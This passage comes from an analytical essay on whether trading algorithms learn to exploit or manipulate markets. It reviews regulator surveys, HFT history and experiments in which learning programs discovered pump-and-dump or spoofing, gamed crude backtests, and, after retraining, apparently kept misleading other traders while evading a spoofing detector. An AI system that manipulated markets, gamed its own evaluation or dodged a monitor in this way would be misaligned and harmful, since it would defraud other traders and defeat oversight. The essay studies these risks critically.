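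The firms told the AFM they didn't think such models made an algorithm more likely to learn manipulation. The AFM was more worried that others would manipulate the models. Many firms feed their models similar facts about the order book, so a trader who knows that imbalance matters can place orders to create one. A firm may also take longer to notice the deception when its model uses imbalance in ten different combinations. Coscia's decoys worked on traders who took large orders for real demand, and a learned forecaster can be misled in the same way. This evidence suggests that machine learning models inside HFT firms were more likely to be misled by spoofing than to engage in it.

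### Price forecasts since 1989

High-frequency trading has separated forecasts from fixed responses since it began. In *A Material Political Economy*, MacKenzie (2016) tells the history of Automated Trading Desk (ATD), which began in Charleston, South Carolina, in 1989 and at its peak bought or sold almost one in ten of the shares traded in the United States. He drew on interviews with early employees and the firm's co-founder, the economist David Whitcomb, and on Whitcomb's frank letters to shareholders.

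Whitcomb and his partner, the statistician James Hawkes, had earlier tried to predict horse races with a regression equation, which estimates an unknown quantity as a weighted sum of known ones. Whitcomb used the same kind of equation to predict a share's price 30 seconds ahead. His inputs included the recent price trend and the size of the best bid relative to the best offer, but the most important was the price of share-index futures in Chicago, which usually moved slightly before the shares did. In the first version he guessed the weights and nothing searched for better ones, so ATD's first forecaster was not an optimizer.

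The firm later used around a hundred variables and added a model that estimated whether a price would rise, fall or stay the same, and how certain that estimate was. The system could place an order and wait at "Normal" certainty, or pay more to trade at once at "High Certainty". People had written both responses, as they did at the Dutch firms three decades later.

ATD's forecasts had predictive power throughout, but at first its trades earned less than they cost in commission. In a test in September 1989, it earned about 2.5 cents a share before costs and paid about 4.5 cents in commission. The following spring, on the New York Stock Exchange, it earned 1.9 cents and paid 3. It started making money only after an investment bank agreed to charge it roughly what the trades cost the bank, in return for most of the profit.

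By 1994 ATD was again making almost no money, and the technique that rescued it was an exploit in the sense used here. Nasdaq's Small Order Execution System (SOES), meant mainly for small investors, automatically filled orders of up to 1,000 shares. Many market makers stopped honouring these orders in the crash of 1987, so the SEC pressed for a rule requiring them to trade at the prices they displayed. Day traders noticed that they could now watch the screens and trade against any market maker who was slow to update a price. The market makers called these traders "SOES bandits", and by the mid-1990s there were more than 2,000 of them.

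ATD's staff sat beside some of the bandits, watched what they did, and asked them why. Then they wrote a program that did the same thing across several hundred stocks, faster than anyone could by hand. A single order could make $250. The bandits had found the gap by watching the market (step 2 on the provenance scale), and ATD learned about it from them (step 1). ATD already had a working price forecaster by then, but it had not detected the gap.

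MacKenzie later interviewed 194 market participants, 54 of them HFT practitioners, for *Material Signals* (2018), a history of the data patterns that HFT algorithms respond to. He traced three of the most important kinds of pattern to features of American share trading that resulted from past conflicts over how to organise it. Programs could learn from these patterns only because people had arranged the market in a way that produced them.

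### Programs that choose their own orders

Reinforcement learning entered trading research as a way for a broker to get the best price, within a few minutes, for shares a fund had already decided to sell. This is a narrower problem than making money. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution* (Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns, 2006) applied the method to a year and a half of order-book data for Amazon, Qualcomm and Nvidia shares. The program had to trade 5,000 or 10,000 shares in two or eight minutes.

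If the program has two minutes and four decisions, it acts every 30 seconds. Each time, it withdraws its old order and places a new limit order for all its remaining shares, choosing only the price. When time runs out, it must sell whatever is left at the market price, however bad.

Learning starts from the end. At the deadline there is no choice to make, so the program can read the cost straight from the recorded order book. One step earlier, it tries every available price, notes what each would have cost, and adds the cost of finishing from there. It then moves back another step and repeats the process. For each situation x and price choice a, it keeps a running average of the cost:

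c(x, a) ← [n · c(x, a) + immediate cost + c(y, p)] / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of times the program has already tried choice a in situation x, y is the situation it ends up in, and p is the best choice in y. Nevmyvaka and colleagues trained the program on twelve months of data and tested it on another six. It improved on simpler strategies by as much as 50 percent.

The program had learned a sensible and familiar strategy. In *Machine Learning for Market Microstructure and High Frequency Trading* (2013), Kearns and Nevmyvaka explain that it priced aggressively when it had many shares left and little time, and otherwise held out for a better price. The details differed from stock to stock, and they thought the real value of machine learning in this area lay in such details, "not in discovering 'surprising' strategies per se". They also mention that the brokers' own hand-tuned algorithms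 may use "exotic order types", which were outside their learning framework. The program could therefore choose its own actions, but it could not choose among exotic order types, the choice that had mattered at Direct Edge.

This program also could not have learned to spoof. It had only one order at a time, always on the side it was actually trading, so it could not place a decoy. During training, the recorded market did not react to its orders, so a decoy would not have influenced other traders.

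Later programs have more choices. In *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, Cheridito and Weiss (2025) let a program divide what it has to trade between market and limit orders. Spoofing depends on traders who respond to imbalances in the order book, and their artificial market includes some. But the program's task was still to get a good price for an order, and the results come from simulations.

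Some learning programs that choose actions have reached live markets. Kearns and Nevmyvaka describe one that splits a large order among dark pools, private venues that don't display waiting orders. If it sends a pool an order for 1,000 shares and only 500 are filled, the pool had only 500 available. If all 1,000 are filled, the pool may have had more, and the program can send a larger order next time. Several brokerage houses adopted the method. Banks also began using reinforcement learning to execute trades, including JPMorgan with LOXM for European shares in 2017 and Royal Bank of Canada with Aiden in 2020. All three programs carry out orders that clients have already placed, deciding such things as when, where and at what price to trade. Such a program could in principle learn a trick that gets its orders filled sooner, so it is a more plausible source of exploits than a forecaster. No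 exploit by any of the three is publicly known.

Sentient Technologies, of San Francisco, probably came closest to handing the whole search for trading strategies over to programs. It used genetic algorithms to evolve strategies and traded on them through a hedge fund. Sentient closed the fund in 2018 after less than two years, which suggests that letting programs invent strategies was not an easy way to make money. It kept the strategies secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them was an exploit.

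### Strategies that nobody could explain

Even when a program found something profitable, a person usually had to approve it. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) draws on interviews with 182 people in the industry between late 2017 and late 2020, 45 of whom were applying machine learning to investment, trading or risk management. A quant at a large British hedge fund described a model that was "the best we had ever done" and had performed well in backtests covering ten years. Senior management refused to trade on it because nobody could say where its predictions came from. A quant at an American fund said that traders would never put money on a model they didn't understand.

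Twelve of the 45 brought up overfitting, which happens when a model is fitted to random noise in past data as if it were a pattern. An overfitted model performs very well on the data it was trained on but fails on new data, and the risk is harder to judge when nobody can understand how the model produces its results. Some quants therefore kept their models as simple as they could, a practice *The virtue of simplicity* (Hansen, 2020) had already examined.

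At firms where managers insisted on an explanation, a strategy found by a program would reach the market only after somebody had understood it. As suggested in the previous section, an exploit found by a program may leave no witness, but at these firms it would have left at least one. Programs there may also have found exploits that managers rejected because nobody could explain them.

High-frequency firms seem to have been less strict. Most of those in the AFM's survey were not very worried about models they couldn't explain, and argued that a supervisor should judge an algorithm by its orders and trades, regardless of how it arrived at them. The difference may come from how long firms hold their positions. A firm that trades thousands of times a day soon learns whether a model works, while a fund that holds positions for months can lose a lot of money before it finds out. If so, an exploit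 that no one understood was more likely to survive in HFT than in the hedge funds where Hansen and Borch heard these stories.

Hansen and Borch also write that machine learning occasionally finds opportunities that no human analyst or trader would have identified. They describe these opportunities as patterns and correlations in data, which a forecasting model can find. They give no example of a model finding a gap in an exchange's rules.

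### What firms were using in 2026

*AI in Trading*, a February 2026 review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, described current practice based on discussions with its members. Firms still most commonly used AI models to provide inputs to a larger system, such as a price forecast or an estimate of how easily a position could be sold. Some firms also let models choose where to send an order or how to split it, which many had done well before the recent advances in AI. The FMSB understood that nobody was yet using generative AI, the category that includes language models, to trade directly.

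The FMSB also reported that no trading system operated with full autonomy. The models sit inside conventional programs, behind limits on price, order size and total position that don't depend on AI, and people can intervene. These safeguards are reassuring about runaway losses, but less so about exploits. A reinforcement-learning program that picks its own orders within such limits could still learn to spoof, even though it isn't fully autonomous, and a cap on order size would only limit how large its decoy orders could be. The FMSB says that such systems need separate controls to detect prohibited patterns of behaviour. Its members run the systems it describes, and it sees no clear need at present for a separate set of AI rules, so its general optimism deserves some caution.

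The FMSB presents its case studies as illustrations, not as reports of what firms have done. In one, a currency dealer uses language models to turn news into trading signals, and reinforcement learning to execute trades and adjust the prices it quotes to clients. In another, two dealers let reinforcement-learning agents make markets in corporate bonds with little human input. The FMSB calls it "conceptually possible" for such an agent to start spoofing even if nobody had designed it to, but doesn't report that any firm has observed this.

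The AFM returned to the subject in April 2026, reporting that market makers and trading firms used "self-learning models" to forecast short-term prices and order flow, and that brokers used AI to route and pace their clients' trades. It said fully autonomous trading by AI agents was "not widespread", and that people typically still had to approve what such systems did. Based on both organisations' evidence, forecasting remained the main use, and programs had gained more control over how to carry out a trade.

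However, "self-learning" is a loose term. It can describe a forecasting model that a firm refits every night or a program that learns by trial and error which orders to send. We therefore can't tell from the 2026 report whether any of the firms that had no reinforcement learning in 2022 have since adopted it. The AFM warns that algorithms could learn to spoof or to keep prices high without any agreement, but it supports this with academic research and an example from a video game, and cites no such case from its own supervision. It also mentions research on autonomous agents that trade cryptocurrency, but that research is about how an attacker could corrupt an agent's memory.

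### Trading ahead of large orders

One of the AFM's warnings describes something an ordinary forecaster might do. Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 500,000 shares priced at $20.00, and its broker's program buys 1,000 every 30 seconds. After ten purchases, a trading firm's model forecasts a price rise, because steady buying like this has usually come before one. Following a fixed instruction, the firm buys 5,000 shares at $20.01. The fund keeps buying, the price reaches $20.04, and the firm sells to the fund, making $150 largely at the fund's expense.

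Nobody at the firm has heard of the fund or told the program to look for one. The model only has weights that link regular purchases to later price rises. The AFM distinguishes this kind of trading from traditional front-running, which relies on inside information, such as a broker's knowledge of a client's order. It fears that large investors will move to less transparent venues if the practice becomes persistent.

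Neither the AFM nor the FMSB documents a firm whose model has learned to do this. Such a case would be hard to document because the firm's records would show only a forecast and a purchase. But the example requires only the technology that the AFM found in 2022, and many firms fit models to this sort of data. It would be surprising if none of those models had learned to detect traces of large orders.

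It is harder to say whether that would be a machine-found exploit. Trading ahead of large orders is not new. Nevmyvaka and colleagues mention in passing that other traders may step in front of large orders, and the SOES bandits were doing something similar in the 1990s. They knew that when Goldman Sachs lowered its bid in certain stocks, other market makers would follow, so they sold at once. MacKenzie thinks this probably worked because the market makers were often also brokers handling large orders for institutions, and their quotes revealed those orders. A bandit didn't need to know about the orders, only to have noticed what usually happened after Goldman lowered its bid. A forecasting model would have learned the pattern in roughly the same way.

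It is also doubtful that anyone is misusing the market's rules. Traders watch the order book to judge supply and demand, and a model that forecasts prices from it serves the same purpose. The firm takes advantage of the broker's program, which buys too predictably. The Norwegian day traders Larsen and Veiby also profited from a program, an automated market maker, but they made it misprice its shares by trading with it, whereas the forecasting model only detects trading that the fund is doing anyway.

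If it counts as an exploit at all, it belongs at step 3, where a machine tunes a person's idea. People decided to buy before prices rise and chose the model's inputs. The program learned which situations come before a rise, and these may include one that nobody at the firm had thought of. This gives some support to the inference from HFT to trained AI systems, because it shows how optimization can lead a program to profit at someone's expense without anyone having planned it. But the program only found another occasion to make the purchase its programmers wrote, rather than a new way of acting.

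A program that chose its own orders might learn to send small orders and cancel them almost immediately to see whether a large buyer reacts. Traders call this pinging, and it gets other traders to reveal private information. A program that only makes forecasts can't discover pinging, because it doesn't place orders.

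## What does an algorithm need before it can find a manipulative strategy?

A program that places its own orders may still be unable to learn to manipulate a market. Manipulation here means moving a price by trading and then profiting from the change. A program can learn this by trial and error only if prices respond to its trades during training. The profit must also be large enough to distinguish from the gains and losses caused by random price movements.

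### A market that reacts

Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, tested whether a program would discover market manipulation that its builder did not intend. Mizuta built an artificial market of simulated traders and had a genetic algorithm search for profitable strategies in it. Each candidate strategy was a list of 800 moves, each to buy, sell or wait. With 10,000 candidates and 1,500 generations, the algorithm tested at most 15 million lists. The number of possible lists is 382 digits long, so the algorithm could succeed only by building on candidates that already did fairly well.

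The simulated traders judged the price partly by the asset's fundamental value, meaning its true worth in the model, and partly by the recent trend. The algorithm learned to push the price up with its own purchases and then sell to the trend-followers. This is an old fraud called pump-and-dump, which the algorithm learned even though none of its three permitted moves specified this strategy.

Mizuta also ran the search in a backtest, where the algorithm's trades did not affect prices. The only strategy it learned there was to buy when the price was below the fundamental value, which is ordinary investing.

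A small example shows why the two results differ. Suppose a share is worth $100 and trades at $100. A program buys ten shares at an average of $100.50, pushing the price to $101. Trend-followers notice the rise and buy, which takes the price to $103, and the program sells them its ten shares at an average of $102, making $15. In a backtest, the recorded price stays at $100, so the same orders earn nothing. However long a search runs on those records, trying to push up the price will never improve a candidate's score.

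The experiment has two weaknesses. Mizuta ran the whole search only once, so we can't tell how often a new search would find the same strategy. The simulated traders also followed trends strongly, with weights of up to 100 on the trend and at most 1 on fundamental value. Pumping the price might not be profitable in a market where traders followed trends less.

Later simulations support the same conclusion. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes Goldstein's work with Winston Dou and Yan Ji, in which several reinforcement-learning programs bought together when an asset's value rose, drove the price past that value, and sold as the price fell back. They profited at the expense of momentum traders, without communicating with each other. According to the abstract in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), the programs converge on this strategy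 when trend-following is strong.

These programs had a planning component, which estimated how a trade now would affect later prices. Goldstein contrasts them with a simpler learner that only reacts to past outcomes and did not develop the same behavior. Pumping costs money before it makes any, so a learner has to connect an early purchase with a profit many steps later. Mizuta's algorithm could do this without planning because it scored each list of 800 moves as a whole, so a list could include an early purchase at a bad price and still score well if it finished well ahead.

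Goldstein argues that such results should carry over to real markets more easily than experiments on people do, because the programs have no awareness of whether they are in a laboratory. That is true, but the simulated traders they profit from might still behave unlike real ones.

### What a backtest leaves out

In *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019), Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues compared the two kinds of test. They first replayed an hour of real order-book data, containing 86,615 events, and had a program buy twice as many shares as sellers were offering at the best price. The price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path, because the recorded orders did not respond to the purchase. They then placed a large buy order in an artificial market with 100 simple simulated traders. The price settled at a new level, because the purchase had changed what the other traders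 held and the prices they saw.

The backtest did include some price impact, the change in price caused by one's own trading. Cheridito and Weiss separate this into direct and indirect effects. A large purchase directly uses up the sell orders waiting in the book, and a program can calculate that effect from recorded data. The indirect effect comes from other people changing their behaviour in response, which recorded data can't reproduce. Pump-and-dump and spoofing both depend on the indirect effect, so even a careful backtest leaves out the market response they exploit.

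Many earlier studies also left out the direct effect of a program's own trades on prices. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) criticizes them for training programs in such idealized markets.

An optimizer trained this way can still find an exploit, but it will be in the backtest. This is specification gaming, and it harms the firm that wrote the test. Suppose the records show a thinly traded share rising from $20.00 to $20.10 over an hour. A crude backtest lets a program buy a million shares at $20.00 and sell them all at $20.10, for an imaginary profit of $100,000. In the real market, those purchases would drive the price far above $20.10 before the program finished buying. Balch and colleagues warn that a learning strategy may depend on price histories that wouldn't exist if the market responded to its trades.

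An algorithm needs feedback to find strategies that work by changing what others do. But an exploit such as using CME's early trade confirmations doesn't depend on anyone's reaction, so a program could in principle find it in recorded data.

### A round trip that makes money

Feedback is of little use if the program can't tell it from chance. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied this problem in a market simple enough to work out on paper. A trader buys or sells an amount v at each of T steps, with sales counted as negative. Two equations set the prices:

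market price after step t = previous market price + f(v) + σ · random shock

price the trader pays or receives = previous market price + κ · v

The function f is the permanent impact, which stays in the price after the trade. The term κ · v is the temporary impact, an extra cost that grows with the size of the trade and affects only that trade. The volatility σ sets how much the price moves for reasons unrelated to the trader. The random shocks follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

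The trader must make a round trip, starting and ending with no holding. On average the random shocks then add nothing to the profit, so any average profit has to come from the trader's own effect on prices. Its expected value is

E = −Σ f(vₜ) · (vₜ₊₁ + … + v_T) − κ · Σ vₜ²

The first sum multiplies each trade's permanent effect on the price by all the net buying after it. If the trader buys early, the later trades are mostly sales, so the bracket is negative and the term adds to the profit. The second sum is the cost of temporary impact.

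Whether a round trip can be profitable depends on the shape of f. Tsaknaki and colleagues used f(v) = θ · v^δ for purchases and its negative for sales. If δ is 1, permanent impact is linear, and selling 10 shares undoes the effect of buying 10. If δ is less than 1, impact is concave, so a large trade moves the price less per share than a small one. They set δ at 0.1, so doubling the size of a trade moves the price only 7 percent further.

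A trader can take advantage of this by buying in many small pieces and selling in a few large ones. If the trader makes n purchases of size α and then T − n sales of size β, the formula becomes

E = (nα/2) · [(n + 1) · f(α) − (T − n − 1) · f(β)] − κ · [nα² + (T − n) · β²]

Tsaknaki and colleagues used T = 21, θ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.0003. With these values, the best strategy that uses only two trade sizes is to buy eighteen times and then sell three times.

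| | Purchases | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 18 | 3 |
| Size of each | 0.184 | 1.101 |
| Permanent price change from each | +0.000084 | −0.000101 |
| Average price, compared with the starting price | +0.00077 | +0.00109 |

Each sale is six times as large as a purchase but moves the price only 1.2 times as far. Together, the purchases raise the price by about 0.0015, and the sales lower it by 0.0003. The trader buys 3.3 units and sells them for about 0.0003 more per unit, after temporary impact. The profit is about 0.001 per round trip, which in the formula is a gain of 0.0023 minus costs of 0.0013.

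Financial theorists usually take such a result as a sign that the model is wrong. *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* (2013) restates Jim Gatheral's proof that, in a standard model of this kind, only linear permanent impact rules out profitable round trips. *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact* (2014) says it is highly implausible that anyone could build a machine that pumps money out of markets, but also says that nobody has proved it impossible.

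Measurements also suggest that permanent impact is close to linear. In *Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact*, Almgren, Thum and colleagues (2005) analysed 29,509 large orders that Citigroup had executed in American shares. They estimated the exponent for permanent impact at 0.891, with a standard error of 0.10, so they could not rule out 1. Tsaknaki and colleagues took the ratios of volatility to impact from this work, but not the exponent. With everything else fixed, raising the exponent δ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the profit from the best two-size round trip to about a nineteenth, and raising it to 0.891 cuts the profit to roughly a trillionth.

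The researchers therefore built the gap into the market themselves. They acknowledge this and write that reinforcement learning doesn't create manipulation where none exists. Their experiment tests whether a program would find such a gap if a market had one.

### How many round trips would reveal the profit?

The expected profit of 0.001 is very small compared with the random variation in a single round trip. Tsaknaki and colleagues ran the two-size strategy 1,000 times at each of three levels of volatility. The standard deviation of the result was 0.0257 at medium volatility (σ = 0.003), about 25 times the expected profit, and 0.1442 at high volatility (σ = 0.0168), about 140 times.

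Repeating the round trip averages out the luck. The uncertainty in an average of N results, its standard error, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of N. A common rule is to take a profit seriously once the average is at least two standard errors above zero. The number of round trips this takes is

N = (2 × standard deviation / expected profit)²

With an expected profit of 0.00104, this comes to about 2,400 round trips at medium volatility and 77,000 at high volatility. After that many, a trader would still have only a 50 percent chance of passing the test, because the measured average is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. An 80 percent chance requires about twice as many round trips.

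Of the three volatility levels, the researchers set only the high one from market data, using Microsoft shares in April 2018. At that level, a round trip lasts 0.39 of a trading day. A trader making one round trip at a time in one stock would need about 120 years to make 77,000.

A high-frequency firm could run the experiment much faster. Random price movement grows with the square root of time, so a share that has high volatility over 0.39 of a day has medium volatility over about five minutes. If the impact of each trade stayed the same, 2,400 five-minute round trips would take about six weeks. But trading faster raises the temporary cost, which reduces the profit. In an example from Almgren and colleagues, buying a tenth of a day's volume in IBM costs 0.22 percent in temporary impact when done over a tenth of a day, and 0.08 percent over half a day. The balance between speed and profit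 would vary from one market to another.

These estimates are a rough guide to what a learning program needs. A program that uses feedback from every step of a round trip can learn more from each attempt than a trader who looks only at the final profit. But the program also has to find the strategy, whereas the estimates assume that the trader already has it and is only testing whether it works.

### Reinforcement learning against a fitted formula

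The learning program in the experiment used two neural networks, one to choose how much to trade and one to estimate the reward that would follow. At each step it received its current holding, the time and the price. It trained on 500 round trips without access to the equations.

The researchers compared it with a method that was given the form of the equations but not the numbers in them. This method estimated θ, κ and δ from either 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, then calculated the best round trip for those estimates. The researchers repeated this 100 times because the result depended heavily on the sample of orders. They also tested two strategies calculated from the true numbers. The table gives average profit per round trip, in units of 0.0001.

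| Method | Low volatility | Medium volatility | High volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best two-size strategy, true numbers | 13 | 14 | 32 |
| Numerical optimization, true numbers | 23 | 25 | 48 |
| Formula fitted to 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Formula fitted to 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| Reinforcement learning, 500 round trips | 5 | 5 | 11 |

At high volatility, no strategy showed a reliable profit, not even those calculated from the true numbers and tested 1,000 times. The positive averages in that column are well within the range of chance. This is expected, since by the sample-size estimate, detecting a profit would take 77,000 tests.

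At medium volatility, reinforcement learning made a small but statistically significant profit and beat the fitted formula with either amount of data. The profit from the formula fitted to 5,000 orders differed significantly from zero in only 5 of the 100 repetitions, about as many as chance would produce, so Tsaknaki and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that it was also profitable here.

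At low volatility (σ = 0.002), the formula fitted to 5,000 orders earned more than twice as much as reinforcement learning. It had ten times as much data, and with less noise it could estimate its parameters well. When fitted to only 500 orders, the formula still lost heavily.

Those losses show the danger of using the right equations with poorly estimated parameters. At medium volatility and with 500 orders, the estimate of δ averaged 0.79, with a standard error of 0.94, when the true value was 0.1. The method calculated an exact plan from its poor estimates and traded on it.

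The learning program's result was also more statistically significant than that of the numerical optimizer, which had the true numbers and earned five times as much. The program's only advantage was that its results varied less, because it traded in smaller amounts.

### A reward that favoured buying

The program arrived at what looks like a pump-and-dump strategy, but the setup gave it a lot of help. In the final strategy, it bought at each of the first twenty steps and sold everything at the last.

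The paper prints the reward at each step as

r = S · v − κ · v²

where S is the price and v is the amount bought. A purchase costs money, so a reward that tracked the trader's cash would have a minus sign in front of S · v. As printed, the program earns a reward for spending. Tsaknaki and colleagues themselves work out that the immediate reward is highest when v = S/(2κ), which is always a purchase.

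The last step was also forced, because the rules required the program to finish with no holding. At step 21 it had to sell whatever it had bought by step 20. A program that buys at every step because buying is rewarded, and then has to sell, will have carried out a pump-and-dump even if nothing in its training linked the buying to the selling.

The researchers also reversed the sign of the first term, and the program switched to selling first and buying back at the end. The sign determined which strategy it learned, because in this market pushing the price down and buying back earns exactly as much as pushing it up and selling. A program guided only by the profit from a complete round trip would have had no reason to prefer either.

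With twenty equal purchases and one sale, the profit formula gives a gain for any purchase smaller than about 0.137 per step. The program could therefore profit by buying steadily in small amounts, without finding a precise plan.

The reported results suggest that the program bought equal amounts at each step. In this model, the standard deviation of the profit is the volatility times the square root of the sum of the squared holdings. If the purchases were equal, the reported standard deviations imply that each was about 0.048. The expected profit from that strategy is 0.00045, close to the 0.0005 in the table.

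The implied amount is almost the same at all three levels of volatility. That is odd if the program learned from profits, because at high volatility a strategy this size would need about 37,000 round trips to show a clear profit, and the program had only 500. Perhaps the researchers trained it once and tested the same strategy three times, or perhaps something other than profit guided it to learn the same thing each time. Either way, the experiment shows how noise limits what a test can detect but gives little information about its effect on learning.

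However, the printed reward doesn't fully explain the program's behavior. At a price of 1, the purchase with the highest immediate reward would be 1,667, far above the program's limit of 15. Buying 15 at every step would have lost about 28 per round trip, but the program traded less and less aggressively as training went on. The cost of selling a large holding at the last step could have caused this, or the code may have differed from the printed formula.

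The experimenters thus supplied the direction of the first twenty trades and the sale at the end, and the program seems to have learned how much to trade. This is still useful evidence that a program can find a profitable manipulative strategy without a model of the market, but weak evidence that it would find one without that guidance. Mizuta's algorithm ran only once, but it is better evidence on the second point because it had to find both the purchases and the sales.

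### Firms that trained on records

The supervised models in the Dutch regulator's survey could not learn that an order could affect what other traders did. If none of the firms ever found that its models had learned to manipulate prices, that is almost no evidence about what an optimizer would do in a market that reacted to it. We should expect a clean record from these models whether or not optimizers tend to manipulate.

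A firm's logs record how the market responded to the orders it sent, and a program could learn from them. But it could learn only about the kinds of order that somebody had already chosen to send. A firm that had never placed a large order and then cancelled it would have no record of how the market reacts.

A firm could instead train a program in a reactive simulation, as Mizuta did, but the program might learn to exploit a flaw in the simulation that the real market doesn't have. In a simulation with the exponent δ set to 0.1, a trader can easily profit by buying in small pieces. If the true value is 0.891, a program that used this strategy in the real market would earn almost nothing from it and still pay the trading costs.

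The remaining option is to experiment with real money. Most of what a program tries early in training is bad, and in a live market each bad attempt loses money. In the market of Tsaknaki and colleagues, buying 1 unit at each of twenty steps and selling all 20 at the end loses about 0.105 on average, enough to wipe out the expected profit from a hundred perfect round trips.

A trader in a live market also can't see what would have happened without the order. Balch and colleagues ran each of their artificial markets twice with the same random numbers, once with the large order and once without, and subtracted one price path from the other, which cancelled most of the noise. In the Citigroup orders that Almgren and colleagues studied, where no such comparison was possible, the average cost was 0.04 percent, while individual orders ranged from a gain of 3.74 percent to a loss of 3.55 percent.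 Their model of price impact typically explained less than 1 percent of the variation.

The cost of gaining live trading experience is less of an obstacle when many people share it. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 language-model agents that traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in early 2026, each with a user's money, and made 7.5 million calls to the model. The agents worked from their users' settings and written strategies rather than adjusting themselves after every trade. But a company that held such records could train on them, and it would have far more live experience than any one trader could afford.

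A program may need only a few attempts to find an exploit when a fixed rule sets the response, because the response is not noisy. A handful of tiny trades was enough to reveal the pattern of the automated market maker that Larsen and Veiby exploited in Norway. The 77,000 round trips were needed to learn how a noisy crowd reacts on average.

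## How much of the discovered strategy did the experimenters supply?

Several researchers have reported that a program rewarded only for making money learned to manipulate a simulated market. Their experiments are the most direct evidence of what an automated optimizer finds when it chooses its own trades. But the person who builds the simulation decides which actions the program can take, how the other traders behave and what earns a reward, and may already have checked that manipulation is profitable. Only the parts of the strategy that the experimenter didn't supply count as the program's discovery.

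### A trader with six moves

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) makes the boldest claim, that a simple learning program "independently discovers spoofing as the optimal strategy". Byrd wanted to know whether an honest developer could produce a spoofing program by accident.

The simulated stock market had 1,010 other traders. Five hundred traded roughly at random around a private valuation. Another 500, the value traders, compared the market price with their own estimate of the share's worth. The last ten stood in for high-frequency firms. They predicted short-term price moves from the imbalance between buy and sell orders in the order book, which made them the traders a decoy order could fool.

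Before training any program, Byrd wrote a spoofer by hand. It bought shares, placed bids just below the best bid, and waited for other traders to push the price up. It kept moving its bids so that nobody filled them, then sold the shares and cancelled the bids. It made an average of $88,985 a day. Byrd also wrote two fixed strategies using the same moves that the learning program would have. The one that didn't spoof made $517 a day, and the one that did made $48,627.

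The learning program had six moves. It could buy a set quantity at once, bid for a set quantity slightly below the current price, sell everything, cancel its waiting orders, replace its waiting bid with a new one near the current price, or do nothing. Its input was up to seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares and whether selling now would meet its profit target. Those facts distinguish at most 128 situations, so with six moves the program had no more than 768 values to learn.

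It learned them by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps an estimate of what each move is worth in each situation. After every move, it adjusts the estimate:

new value = (1 − η) · old value + η · (reward + γ · value of the best next move)

Here η sets how far one result shifts the estimate, and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. The reward was the profit or loss on each sale, minus a small charge for every request sent to the exchange, so a decoy bid cost a little and earned nothing directly. But suppose the charge is $1 and a bid usually raises the price enough that selling earns $5,000. With γ at 0.99, the value of placing the bid moves towards 0.99 × $5,000 − $1, or $4,949, so the program learns to favor the bid without any concept of a decoy.

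Byrd trained the program for ten simulated days, tested it for ten more, and repeated this ten times for each size of bid. At four of the six sizes, it earned more than both reference spoofers, making up to $120,997 a day. It also had rare but very large losses, probably on days when somebody filled its bids, a problem Sarao also complained about to his programmers.

To check how the learning program was making money, Byrd used a spoofing detector, a neural network trained on about 1.7 million sequences of 20 order actions. On the detector's scale from 0 to 1, the program averaged 0.755, compared with 0.842 for the fixed spoofing strategy and zero for the honest one. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Byrd's hand-written spoofer supplied all the examples of spoofing in the training data, and the detector could identify them almost perfectly just from the pattern of placing and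 cancelling orders. A high score might partly reflect a habit of cancelling.

The other traders' profits and losses are more convincing evidence. When the program used bids of 1,500 shares, the ten imbalance traders together lost about $5 million a day, while the random and value traders gained. The hand-written spoofer had produced the same pattern. The program kept only about 2 percent of what the imbalance traders lost, and nearly all the rest went to bystanders.

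### What remained for the program to find

Byrd supplied the traders that the discovered strategy exploited, and they were unusually easy to exploit. Nine of the ten imbalance traders lost an average of $546,697 a day each but kept relying on the order book. Real firms do use imbalance to forecast prices, so the weakness is realistic, but a real firm losing that much would have stopped trading on imbalance the same day.

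The moves also contained parts of the strategy. Byrd set the size of the bid in advance. The move that replaces a waiting bid does in one step what the hand-written spoofer did to keep its decoys from trading. The program could tell from one of its seven facts when the market had moved and the bid might need replacing. The fixed spoofing strategy had already made a profit by combining these pieces.

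The program still had to learn that bidding for more shares while it held some would raise the price at which it could sell. It also had to put the moves in a workable order. Each move was acceptable by itself, and nobody instructed the program to combine them this way, so it made a real but small discovery.

In Byrd's defence, nobody rewarded spoofing. The charge for each request slightly discouraged it, and the program started with a small bias towards doing nothing. The program could also have profited honestly, since a restricted version that could only buy, sell or wait made $405 a day and lost money on just 5 percent of days. Any developer would want a trading program to be able to place and cancel bids, so allowing these moves was hardly a trap.

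That defence is sound, but spoofing paid between 46 and 234 times as much as the honest fixed strategy, depending on the size of the bid. With a gap that wide, any profit-maximizing program that worked properly would choose spoofing. The experiment shows that a learning program will adopt manipulation when it is enormously profitable and can be reached in a few moves. It doesn't show how often real markets offer such opportunities.

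Byrd then tried to train the program not to spoof. One method multiplied the reward for a profitable sale by (1 − detector score), so a sale that looked like spoofing received little reward. The other made suspicious moves less likely. The detector scores fell to 0.072 and 0.043, and the programs still made about $20,000 and $22,000 a day. Byrd concludes that they profited without learning to spoof.

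That conclusion is doubtful. The retrained programs made about forty times as much as the honest strategy, and most of the imbalance traders lost about fifty times as much as they did when the honest strategy was trading. The programs were probably still misleading them, either in occasional bursts or in some way the detector didn't recognise. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only discourage behaviour the detector recognises. If the programs did find a new way to mislead other traders, it would be the most original thing any program did in this experiment, because Byrd had not written an example of it.

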